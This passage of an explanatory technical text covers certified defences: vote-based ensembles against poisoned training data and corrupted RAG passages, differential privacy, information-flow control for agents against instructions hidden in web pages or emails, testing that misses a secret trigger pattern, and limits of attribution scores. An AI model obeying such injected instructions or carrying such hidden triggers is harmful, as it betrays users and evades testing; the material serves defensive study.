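Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on two sets of images and two tables. For the tables, the model predicts a temperature or a house price, and a prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true temperature or 15% of the true price. The ensemble's prediction is the median of the submodels' predictions. The same counting works here because the median exceeds a threshold exactly when more than half of the submodels' predictions do.

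| Dataset | Features | Submodels | Accuracy of one model with all features | Accuracy of ensemble | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 1,024 | 115 | 95.4% | 62.4% | 13 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 60 | 99.6% | 87.2% | 12 |
| Temperatures (Weather) | 128 | 21 | 92.6% | 76.1% | 4 |
| House prices (Ames) | 352 | 21 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 3 |

A median certificate of 13 means that at least half of the test images get the right class and would keep it if any 13 pixels changed. Achieving this robustness lowers accuracy by between 12 and 33 percentage points.

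Those settings give the largest median certificates, and settings with smaller certificates lose less accuracy. On CIFAR-10, 5 submodels give an accuracy of 91.8% and a median certificate of 2, while 25 submodels give 78.6% and 8. With 250 submodels, accuracy drops to 53.5% and the median certificate to 5, because each submodel receives only about four pixels and many vote wrongly.

Part of the loss comes from combinations of features that no single submodel receives in full. Suppose a payment is suspicious only if the card's country differs from the country of purchase. If these two fields go to different submodels, neither submodel can compare them, and voting can't recover the comparison. The choice of partition can therefore matter a lot. For images, giving each submodel pixels spaced evenly across the picture raised the share of certified predictions by up to 15.6 percentage points compared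 with a random split. For tables, Hammoudeh and Lowd found no consistent advantage over a random split.

The certificate also depends on the voting rule. Under simple voting, a submodel that votes for a third class does nothing to protect the winner. In a run-off, every submodel also votes between the top two classes, so those that first voted for a third class count too. On CIFAR-10, using a run-off raised the median certificate from 11 to 13 without retraining. The image results in the table use a run-off.

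The main alternative, *randomised ablation*, runs one model on up to 100,000 random selections of an input's features. Its certificates hold only with high probability and don't cover changes to the training data. At a median certificate of 10 pixels on CIFAR-10, it reached 64.7% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the partition. It took 5.4 seconds to certify an image, compared with about 7 milliseconds for the partition. Methods that give this kind of guarantee therefore usually seem to lose a lot of accuracy, and partitioning is one of those that lose less and need less computation.

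### One reader for each training example

The same counting works for the rows of a training set. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training examples into groups, trains one classifier on each group and lets the classifiers vote. Adding or removing one example changes only one group, so it can change only one vote. A prediction is therefore certain to stay the same if the number of insertions and deletions is at most half the vote gap. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may belong in a different group.

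| Images | Classifiers | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

When 3,000 classifiers each learn to read digits from about 20 images, their vote is right 93% of the time, even though each classifier alone is wrong half the time. The harder tasks need more examples per classifier, so far fewer classifiers can vote on them.

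The proof requires that an example's group depend only on the example itself. If a program assigned examples to groups in turn, inserting one at the top of the list would move all the others to new groups. Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values, divide by the number of groups, and use the remainder as its group number. Training must also be repeatable, so they sort each group and fix the random seed.

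The borrowed training code had a small leak. It rescaled every image with constants computed from the full training set, so each example could influence every classifier, which would have invalidated the certificates. Computing the constants separately for each group fixed this. Rescaling a table before splitting it into training and test data is the same mistake.

The method loses much less accuracy if only the labels need protection. In a second version, every classifier can learn from all the images, but each label is used to train only one classifier. With 1,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, this version is 89.0% accurate and has a median certificate of 392 changed labels. Accuracy was only 44.5% when the same number of classifiers had to divide up the images too. It is therefore better to limit only the inputs that an attacker could plausibly change.

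### When several readers help

In the earlier example, letting three submodels use each feature cut the certificate from 4 to 1, but the number of submodels stayed the same. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) uses each training example in a fixed number of classifiers and increases the total number of classifiers by the same factor, so each classifier still trains on the same share of the data.

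Suppose each example has three readers, and 75 classifiers vote 51 to 24. The gap is 27, and one example can reduce it by at most 6, so simple counting again gives a certificate of 4. But the method also checks how each example's readers voted, because a classifier that already votes for the runner-up can't reduce the gap further. If two of an example's readers vote for the winner and one for the runner-up, the example can reduce the gap by at most 4.

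The method splits the training data into 75 small groups, works out the largest reduction each group could cause, and adds these up from largest to smallest until the total exceeds the gap. Suppose three groups could each cause a reduction of 6, and the other 72 could each cause a reduction of 4. Five changed examples could reduce the gap by at most 6 + 6 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 26, which isn't enough to change the winner. A sixth would bring the total to 30, which exceeds the gap. The certificate is therefore 5, one more than simple counting gives.

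Wang and colleagues report that this raised the share of certified predictions by up to 3.05 percentage points for digits, 3.87 for everyday objects and 4.77 for traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy. However, using three readers per example requires training three times as many classifiers.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tried the same approach for features, with less success. On CIFAR-10 with readers assigned at random, increasing the number of readers per pixel from one to 40 raised the share of images certified against four changed pixels from 60.8% to 64.3%. An evenly spaced partition with one reader per pixel did better, at 67.6%.

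### Reading documents in isolation

Many systems answer questions by searching for relevant passages and adding them to a language model's prompt, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). If the model reads all the passages together, one malicious passage can control the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which divides the passages into groups, asks the model for a separate response to each group and combines the responses.

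Combining the responses is harder than counting votes because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One of the two methods counts each keyword at most once per response. The model then writes a final answer from the keywords with high counts, without seeing the passages again.

Suppose there are ten passages in ten groups, and a keyword needs a count of at least 3 to make the list. "Everest" has a count of 8 and "Fuji" has a count of 1. Replacing one passage can change any count by at most 1, so "Everest" stays on the list and "Fuji" stays off it. Only keywords with a count of 2 or 3 could join or leave, so if there are none, the list stays the same. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt must then give the same answer whatever the replacement passage says. This proves that the answer doesn't depend on any single passage.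 Counting a language model's connections couldn't prove that.

The other method combines the responses one token at a time. For each group, the model computes the probability of every next token, and the system adds these probabilities across the groups. Suppose the totals for the two leading tokens are 6.2 and 2.5. One bad passage can change each total by at most 1, so the first token keeps its lead. The argument is the same as for votes, except that a group can divide its vote among several tokens.

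Xiang and colleagues mostly allowed one malicious passage among ten. On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that RobustRAG's answer would stay correct whatever the malicious passages contained. They could prove this for none of the ordinary system's answers. In tests, RobustRAG reduced the success rate of two known kinds of attack from over 90% to about 10%. The gap between the proven 38% and these test results may mean that the proof is too cautious for many questions, that the tested attacks weren't the strongest possible, or both.

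Isolating the passages did not reduce accuracy on this dataset, but it can on questions that need facts from several passages. If one passage gives the length of the Nile and another the length of the Amazon, the model cannot determine from either one alone which river is longer. Putting more passages in each group reduces this problem, but a malicious passage then spoils a larger share of the responses. No way of combining responses can help if malicious passages outnumber the useful ones.

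A later system, *PRA-RAG* (2026), lets the groups overlap. By default, it retrieves eight texts and samples several subsets of three. Each text is in 21 of the 56 possible subsets, so one malicious text leaves 35 (63%) unaffected. Two leave only 20 (36%). The default experiments poison only one text (20% of eight, rounded down), so their results provide little evidence about an attacker who controls two.

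### Limiting each example's pull during training

Partitioning limits who reads an example. Differentially private training lets a single network read every example but limits how strongly each one can affect the weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each based on a batch of examples. For every example in the batch, the program computes a gradient, which here means the direction and distance that this example would push the weights. The private version of a step works as follows:

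1. If an example's gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C. This is called *clipping*.
2. Add up the clipped gradients.
3. Add random noise in proportion to C, and use the result to change the weights.

With C = 1, clipping shrinks a gradient of length 8 to length 1 and leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged. Adding or removing one example therefore changes the sum by at most 1. Clipping directly enforces the kind of sensitivity bound that Fuzz derives from types. It doesn't require a Lipschitz constant for the network, so it works for deep networks and networks with attention layers. The main restriction is that the network must process each example separately. If a layer rescaled its values by the average over the batch, one example could change the gradients of the others, and clipping wouldn't limit that effect.

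The amount of noise needed also depends on how many times an example is used. An example that takes part in k steps can move k different sums by up to C each, so the total movement, measured as one straight-line distance, is at most C·√k. For 100 steps, this limit is 10 times the limit for one step, so the program needs 10 times as much noise for the same guarantee. This calculation applies to Gaussian noise and the looser (ε, δ) form of privacy. Adding up a loss of ε for each step would give a factor of 100. The final privacy claim therefore combines a read count for each example with a limit on the strength of each read.

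The claim also depends on what counts as one example. If each document counts as one, the guarantee for someone who wrote 50 of the training documents is much weaker than for a single document. The same is true of a text that appears in 50 copies.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes the largest open-weight language model that developers had trained privately from the start. Its developers tested whether the model would reproduce passages from its training data, exactly or approximately, and detected no such memorisation. This result is consistent with the privacy guarantee, but the proof depends only on the clipping, the noise and the counting, not on the test. The model still performs worse than models trained without privacy. To limit the loss, the developers worked out how performance changes with the privacy level and the amount of computation, and used the results to plan the training.

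Wang and colleagues point out that defences against poisoned data and protections for privacy both aim for a model that one example can't change much. A vote certificate is certain but applies to only one prediction, and there may be no certificate if the vote is close. A privacy guarantee covers everything the trained model will ever output, but it only limits how much the probabilities can change.

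### Additive models

A *neural additive model* has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

F(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Suppose f₂ takes an applicant's age as input. The largest change age can make to the score is the difference between the highest and lowest values of f₂, whatever the other features are. If f₂ is constant, the model does not use age. Both are easy to check if f₂ is small. With one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units, its graph has at most 51 straight pieces, so a program can find the highest and lowest values by computing f₂ at the bends and the two ends of the age range.

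This form also makes single predictions easier to explain. As with VERIX, an explanation is a set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction while the others vary within a given distance. For general networks, finding the smallest such set can take an exponential number of calls to a verifier. For additive models, the number of calls grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, because each feature affects the score independently of the others. Suppose a score is 5 points above the threshold, and four features could lower it by at most 1, 1.5, 2 and 4 points. The first three could lower it by only 4.5 points together, so they can all vary, and the smallest explanation is the fourth feature alone.

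The drawback is that the model can't represent interactions between features. For instance, it can't learn that a large loan is risky only for someone with a low income. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study additive models whose parts can each read several features in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* They prove that finding the smallest explanation for these models is as hard as for general networks, even if no part reads more than a fixed number of features.

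The difficulty comes from features that several parts share. In one of their examples, three features have values of 0 or 1. One part reads x₁ and x₂, and another reads x₂ and x₃. With x₁ and x₃ fixed at 1, the parts behave as follows:

| x₂ | First part | Second part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is positive either way, so x₁ and x₃ are a sufficient explanation. But a method that finds the worst case for each part separately gets −2 twice, for a total of −4, and can't confirm that the explanation is sufficient. Interval arithmetic has the same problem with x − x.

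Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways to make the problem manageable. One is to accept this mistake and find the smallest explanation that still passes the separate worst-case test. This explanation is always valid but may be larger than necessary. The other is to design the model so that features interact only within small groups. Each group then acts like a single feature in an ordinary additive model, and the method finds the smallest valid explanation.

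They tested both on nine tabular datasets, letting features vary by up to 0.1. With small groups, the method's average explanation was smaller on all nine datasets than those from two methods that remove one feature at a time. On a German credit dataset, its average explanation contained 31% of the features, compared with 55% and 66% for the other two, and took 216 seconds, compared with 1,620 and 3,064. The method was also the fastest on seven of the nine datasets. When the models could combine any two features and the method used the separate worst-case test, it gave the smallest average explanation on only four datasets.

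Restricting interactions to small groups lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points compared with allowing all pairs, and raised it on some datasets. So for tables like these, a designer can make proofs much easier with little or no loss of accuracy. Larger interactions are harder to handle. On a bike-rental dataset, letting parts read four features instead of two raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but the method no longer solved every case.

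### Tracking labels around a language model

None of these designs limits what a standard language model does with its prompt. A system can instead assume that the model uses the whole prompt, and control what happens to the output. This matters most for *agents*, language models that can call tools to, for example, send an email or change a file. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or message, and an agent that reads them may carry them out.

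*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a system that labels data by whether they are confidential and whether they come from a trusted source. Whenever the agent receives a message, FIDES merges the message's labels into a running label for the conversation. Every later response and tool call gets that label, and fixed rules specify which labels each tool accepts. This is the information-flow analysis described earlier, with the language model treated as a single step that may use all its inputs. The analysis is sound for any model because it relies on no assumptions about the weights.

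The assumption can block harmless actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a client's email and put the proposed meeting in the calendar. Because the email comes from outside, everything after it in the conversation is untrusted, including the calendar entry "Tuesday, 3 pm". If the calendar accepts only trusted data, the system refuses the user's request, but if it accepts untrusted data, an attacker's email can add entries too. A person could approve each such action, but this takes time and defeats some of the purpose of having an agent.

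The problem grows as data pass through the model repeatedly. If an agent reads ten sources and writes a summary, the summary carries the labels of all ten, even if it uses only one. Anything based on the summary inherits those labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this *label explosion*. Eventually, every piece of data has every label, so the labels no longer help to decide anything.

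One remedy is to shorten the prompt. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies the messages that influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. The new response can safely drop the other messages' labels because the model didn't read those messages the second time. Misidentifying the influential messages can make the response worse, but it can't give the model access to the messages left out. A small gap remains because the choice of messages depends on the full prompt, so a malicious message could affect which others the system keeps, even if it is left out itself.

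Another remedy is to stop outside data from deciding what the agent does next. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what influences agents, a system called CaMeL separates control of the agent's steps from the data those steps handle. In the calendar example, the client's email could then supply the meeting time but couldn't add a step that forwards the user's files. This approach is limited because some tasks require an agent to follow outside instructions, such as a program's installation guide.

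*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also proposes replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. This would reduce label explosion, but a guarantee would need a proven upper limit on each source's influence, which verifiers and Lipschitz bounds can't yet provide for a large language model.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool meant to trace the influence itself. It looks for cases where an agent rewords outside data, bases a decision on it, or stores it in memory and uses it in a later session. In 400 test scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint was substantially better than FIDES at detecting when data from a given source reached a sensitive action. But it works offline, so it is more useful for auditing an agent's actions than for preventing them. Its results are also estimates, and it would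 give no warning if it missed an influence.

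## Testing usage without proof

Testing is often the only option for the largest models, which verifiers can't yet handle, and for closed models, whose weights are usually secret. The basic test is to change one input, hold the others fixed and record whether the output changes.

If changing an input changes the output even once, that proves the model depends on the input, provided that the model is otherwise repeatable. A language model that picks its words at random can give two different replies to the same prompt, so a tester should fix the random seed or compare the probabilities of replies. If the output never changes, the tests support only a statistical claim that the model does not depend on the input.

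### How much clean tests show

Let p be the probability that one random test changes the output. The probability that n independent tests all leave the output unchanged is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn), which is 5% when pn is about 3. If no test changes the output, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. For 3,000 tests, this limit is 0.1%.

A dependence can easily fall below this limit. Suppose a model uses an applicant's age only when 20 random bits elsewhere in the record match a secret pattern. About one random test in a million matches the pattern, so the model passes all 3,000 tests about 99.7% of the time. Even if every match exposed the dependence, a 95% chance of catching it would require about 3.1 million tests.

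The statistical claim is still true for this model, because one in a million is less than 0.1%. But it covers only inputs that resemble the random tests, and anyone who knows the pattern can trigger the dependence at will. The tests must also be independent. Changing the age 300 times in each of ten records gives 3,000 results but covers only ten settings of the other inputs.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that tests reveal much more if the model has a known Lipschitz constant, because the output then can't jump and return within an arbitrarily narrow range. Suppose the constant is 1, an input can rise by up to 0.05, and the tester wants to detect any output change of 0.01 or more. If the output differs from its starting value by 0.01 at some point, it also differs at every point in the range less than 0.01 away. These points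 make up at least a fifth of the range, so 11 tests at random points have a better than 90% chance of finding the change.

With the same constant, two well-placed tests can prove a limit on how much the output changes. Every increase between 0 and 0.05 is within 0.01 of 0, 0.02 or 0.04, so if the output is the same at those three points, it can't move by more than 0.01 anywhere in the range. This proof covers only one setting of the other inputs, and the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that random testing needs roughly 20,000 model runs to have a 90% chance of detecting a change of this size.

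### Testing how many inputs matter

A function that depends on at most k of its inputs is a *k-junta*. *Junta testing* is the theory of how many queries a tester needs to recognise one. In each query, the tester chooses a value for every input, usually yes or no, and sees only the output.

A few queries can't distinguish a k-junta from a function that differs from it on a single input, so the tester only has to accept every k-junta, and reject every function that is ε-far from all k-juntas, with probability at least 2/3. A function is ε-far from all k-juntas if each of them disagrees with it on at least a fraction ε of all possible inputs. For any other function, the tester may give either answer. Repeating the test and taking a majority vote raises the probability of a correct answer above 2/3.

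The standard method, by Blais, works as follows:

1. Divide the inputs at random into groups. The number of groups depends on k, but not on the number of inputs.
2. Pick two random settings of the inputs that agree on every group already known to matter.
3. If their outputs differ, some other group must matter. Find one by switching half of the remaining groups at a time from the first setting to the second. With 1,024 groups, this takes about ten queries.
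4. Repeat, and reject the function if more than k groups turn out to matter.

A rejection is a proof, because each of those groups contains at least one input that affects the output, but an acceptance is only statistical evidence. The method needs on the order of k/ε random pairs and k searches of about log k queries each. None of these numbers depends on the total number of inputs.

The number of queries depends heavily on the exact task. The table leaves out constant factors and some logarithms.

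| Task | Later queries can depend on earlier answers | All queries fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | k log k + k/ε | k^1.5/ε |
| Inputs follow an unknown distribution | (k log k)/ε | at least 2^(k/3) |
| Small departures from a k-junta must pass | – | about 2^√k |

Chen, Servedio and colleagues (2017) proved in *Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta testing* that no method with fixed queries can use substantially fewer than k^1.5/ε of them. The second row matters when some inputs are much more common than others, as in a table of real applicants. In this case, Bshouty's adaptive method needs about (k log k)/ε queries, but according to *Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2018), fixing the queries in advance makes the number needed exponential in k. For k = 60, 2^(k/3) is about a million.

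The last row is the most relevant to trained networks, because a standard tester may reject a model that uses ten inputs strongly and a thousand others very slightly. *Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators* (2024) describes a tester that must accept any function close enough to a k-junta, and shows that it uses close to the fewest queries possible when all queries are chosen in advance.

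For very small ε, *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (2026) gives a test that uses on the order of k·2^k + 1/ε queries. Ignoring constants, this is about 20,000 queries when k = 10 and ε = 0.0001, compared with 100,000 for k/ε.

None of these tests would reliably catch the secret pattern. If a model uses ten inputs, and also uses age only when the 20 bits match, it differs from a 10-junta in at most about one case in a million. A tester with ε = 0.01 is allowed to accept this model and almost certainly will.

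### What attribution scores measure

Many tools for explaining models give each input a score for its contribution to one output. The simplest score is the gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change. Two other common methods compare the input with a *baseline*, such as a record of all zeros:

- *Integrated gradients* moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. An input's score is its average slope along the way, multiplied by the distance it moves.
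- *Shapley values* start with every input at its baseline value and switch them to their actual values one at a time. An input's score is the change in the output when it switches, averaged over all possible orders. SHAP, a popular tool, usually draws the baseline values from the training data.

For the test network at (2, 1, 5), with a baseline of zeros, both methods give scores of 2 for x1, 10 for x2 and 0 for x3. These are the inputs' exact contributions to x1 + 10·x2. They are better than the Fuzz labels, which assigned 4 to x3, because the scores depend on the function and not on how the program computes it.

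But a score of 0 doesn't prove that an input has no effect. Both methods are *complete*, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. If a function has only one input, that input must receive the whole difference. Take two functions at x = 6, with a baseline of 0:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 6 | Score | Slope at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
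| \|x − 3\| − 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first function responds to every small change at x = 6 but scores 0, while the second is flat there but scores 1.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this mismatch into a general theorem. A user wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows as one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. For example, the output might either stay constant or rise. The user sees only the scores and can apply any rule to them, including a random one. The theorem makes three assumptions:

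- The scoring method is complete. In a model that adds up separate functions of its features, it also scores each feature as if that feature's function were the whole model.
- The feature can move beyond the distance δ, and the baseline gives some probability to values there.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the current value with any function made of two linear pieces further away. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition when the behaviour itself is piecewise linear.

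Let a be the user's lowest chance of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and b the lowest chance over all models with the second. By the theorem, a + b ≤ 1. Tossing a coin gives a = b = 1/2, so a user with the scores cannot guarantee doing better than guessing.

The proof constructs two models with opposite behaviours and the same scores. The scores depend on the baseline, so changing a model's behaviour far from the current input can shift a score to any desired value without affecting its behaviour nearby. The user's rule takes identical scores as input for both models, so it must give the same answer for both.

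This is a worst-case result, but errors can also be common in simple families of models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider functions such as a·x² − x at x = 1, where a follows a standard normal distribution. If the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the score is 0.36a − 1, while the slope is 2a − 1. The score and the slope have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time.

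Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature increases the output more than lowering it, and if the output is unusually responsive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and two related methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. As an example of the practical consequences of misreading attributions, they cite research on cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that some eligibility rules had no effect on survival.

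### Irrelevant inputs with high scores

A Shapley value can also be largest for an input that is irrelevant to the prediction. Here, "irrelevant" means that the input is in no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, which is how Bassan and colleagues define local redundancy. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no inputs and these outputs:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | −3 | 0 |
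| x1 = 1 | 1 | 0 |

At x1 = x2 = 1, the output is 0. Fixing x2 guarantees this whatever x1 is, while fixing x1 doesn't, so only x2 is relevant. Now take all four combinations as equally likely for the baseline, which gives an average output of −0.5:

- If x1 switches first, the average rises from −0.5 to 0.5. When x2 follows, it falls to 0.
- If x2 switches first, the average rises from −0.5 to 0. When x1 follows, it stays at 0.

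The Shapley value of x1 is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and that of x2 is (−0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0, so all the attribution goes to x1, the irrelevant input.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives an example of a decision tree with four features, where the irrelevant one has the largest score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions of any number of variables. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also reports such cases in tests on datasets, for both exact Shapley values and SHAP.

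### What the scores are good for

A defender of Shapley values could reply that x1 does matter to the model in this example, because changing it would move the output by 4 if x2 were 0. The score averages over such cases, while relevance concerns what guarantees one prediction, so the two can reasonably differ. The critics' examples show that a score can't replace a proof about a prediction, but it may still be useful for describing a model.

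A nonzero exact Shapley value also proves that a model uses an input, provided the method draws baseline values without regard to the actual ones. In that case, switching an unused input to its baseline value never changes the output, so its exact score is 0. The proof fails for versions that infer missing values from known ones. For instance, if a model reads only years of experience, an applicant's age still gets a nonzero score because knowing it changes the expected experience.

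Bilodeau and colleagues accept that most methods are correct for linear models, and that gradients are reliable for small enough changes. Scores can also help a tester decide what to test first. If a gradient suggests that a postcode affects a loan decision, the tester can confirm this by changing the postcode, and the confirmed result does not depend on the score.

Rankings are least reliable when inputs carry similar information. If two columns are nearly identical, two equally accurate models might each rely on a different one. A ranking of the columns then can't both be faithful to each model and stay the same after retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general version of this conflict and checks the proof by computer. Leaving the two columns unranked avoids the problem but makes the ranking incomplete.

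### An attribution with a guarantee

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers almost any model, but a designer who knows how a model works can sometimes prove more. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) does this for ensembles that use a base model to classify many random subsets of an input's features and then output the most common class. As with the vote certificates for ensembles, the proof depends on how many votes each feature can affect.

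For an input with d features and subsets of size k, the score of feature i for a class is

(1/d) · Pr(the base model picks that class | the subset contains i).

The scores add up to the class's share of the vote. Computing them takes about 0.03 seconds because the ensemble has already made the necessary predictions.

The method guarantees that if an attack changes the ensemble's decision on an input x by altering at most T features, at least D(x, T) of the altered features are among the e features with the highest scores for the new class. It computes D(x, T) from limits on the vote shares and scores of x before the attack.

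Suppose a text has 20 words, each subset contains 4 of them, and the vote is 65% to 35%. An attacker changes one word. The reasoning is as follows:

1. To bring the vote to 50:50, the attack must convert 15% of all subsets.
2. Only the 20% of subsets that contain the changed word can convert. Among those, the new class's share must rise by 0.15/0.20, or 75 percentage points.
3. Any other word shares only 3/19 of its subsets with the changed word, so its share can rise by at most 16 points.
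4. If every word's share was between 25% and 45% before the attack, the changed word must end at 100%, and no other word can exceed 61%. The changed word therefore has the highest score.

In tests on images, each feature was one of 256 square patches, and the method listed the top 5%. If an attacker could change one patch, the average share certain to appear on the list was 96% for ImageNette, an easy set of photographs, and 90% for CIFAR-10. If the attacker could change five, the averages were 84% and 64%.

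These figures have a stated confidence of 99% because the vote shares come from random samples. The theorem ranks the altered input's features by their exact scores, but the working system estimates those scores. The printed formula for the upper limits repeats the parameters of the lower ones, which makes the upper limits too low. Anyone who rebuilds the method should use the standard formula instead.

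The guarantee is also narrower than a usage certificate. D(x, T) requires the original input, which someone who receives only the altered version doesn't have. An unused feature usually gets a score above 0 because the subsets that contain it still vote. The list can expose an attacker's changes, but a feature's score doesn't show whether the ensemble uses it.

### Which passages a language model used

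The usual test for a language model, called *leave-one-out* testing, removes a passage from the prompt and measures how much less likely the original response becomes. A prompt of 98 sentences needs 98 such tests, and removing one sentence at a time can miss duplicated information, as with the two forbidden words in the message filter.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many sentences at once:

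1. Pick a random subset of the sentences, where each sentence has an even chance of staying.
2. Compute the probability p of the original response with only those sentences, and convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Repeat this several times, and fit a formula that gives each sentence a fixed weight and predicts the log-odds by adding the weights of the sentences present. The fitting method sets most weights to 0.
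4. Use the weights as scores. A weight of 3 means that removing the sentence should divide the odds by about 20.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences because only two of them mattered much. The method can also detect duplicates. Suppose the log-odds are 3 if at least one of two sentences is present and −3 if both are missing. The average is 3 with a given sentence present and 0 without it, so each sentence gets a weight of about 3. Leave-one-out gives both a weight of 0. However, the formula then wrongly predicts that removing just one of them would lower the log-odds.

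Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure accuracy by removing new random sets of sentences and comparing the predicted order of the effects with the real one. A perfect match scores 1. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, report these scores for four methods on Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Questions on one article (TyDi QA) | Questions on several documents (HotpotQA) | News summaries (CNN/DM) |
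|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

ContextCite predicts the effects of removal very well, but the comparison favours it because it learns from the same kind of random removal that the measure uses. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with less computation. One of its shortcuts is to run the tests on a smaller model, though *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that smaller models give less faithful scores. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns once per model how to use attention weights to predict the effects of removal, so it doesn't need to fit a new formula for every response.

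Trinh and colleagues also tested what happens when a model has already been trained on the information in a passage. They trained models on one collection of cybersecurity texts and built 1,987 questions, each with three passages from that collection and three from texts the models hadn't been trained on. Training changed the rankings of the passages considerably, with an overlap between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. When they adapted the methods to identify which passages a model had been trained on, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

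They regard this as a failure because a passage that supports the answer can get a low score. But the low score may be correct as a measure of dependence, since the answer depends less on the passage if the model would give the same answer without it. It would still be wrong to conclude that the passage is unrelated to the answer, or that replacing it with a false one would have no effect.

A passage can also be sufficient for an answer without being necessary, because other passages can support the same answer. With Qwen3 32B, the largest model tested, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest were enough to recover the full gain in accuracy from the context. Removing them lost only 44% of that gain, so the other three passages could partly replace them.

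In a long response, a passage may influence the conclusion indirectly, through an early reasoning step. ContextCite can score a single statement, but it holds the earlier part of the response fixed, so the conclusion may seem not to depend on the passage. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, also estimate how each generated part influences later ones and add up the influence along every route from the prompt. They report average improvements in faithfulness of up to 40%.

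Asking the model which passage it used takes much less compute but is unreliable. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B which document would change its decision most if removed. On 200 questions, its answer matched the leave-one-out result only 26% of the time. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) presents a way to train models to give better reports, using labels based on how each model's answers change when the information is removed. Even a model that learned these labels perfectly could miss duplicated information, because removing one copy might not change its answer.

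## Checking whether a certificate holds

The recipient of a certificate usually sees only the result, such as "verified" next to a model's name. Relying on that result can be a mistake for three reasons: the computation behind it may be faulty, the proof may apply to something other than the system in use, or the claim may be true but not useful for the recipient's purpose.

### Bugs in a published certifier

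In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray examine a certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published in 2021. It bounds how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the input moves. It certifies a prediction if the winning class leads every other class by more than that bound times ε, the distance the input may move. The program had three faults that an attacker could exploit:

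1. At each step of computing a layer's norm, it rescales a list of numbers to length 1. To avoid dividing by 0, it first adds 10⁻⁹ to the length. If the length is 10⁻¹⁰, the rescaled list has length 10⁻¹⁰/(10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁹), or about 0.09, instead of 1. For layers with small weights, the final bound is then too low.
2. If classes tie for the highest score, the program never compares them with each other. When all the classes have the same score, it therefore compares nothing and certifies the prediction at any distance, although the slightest change could break the tie.
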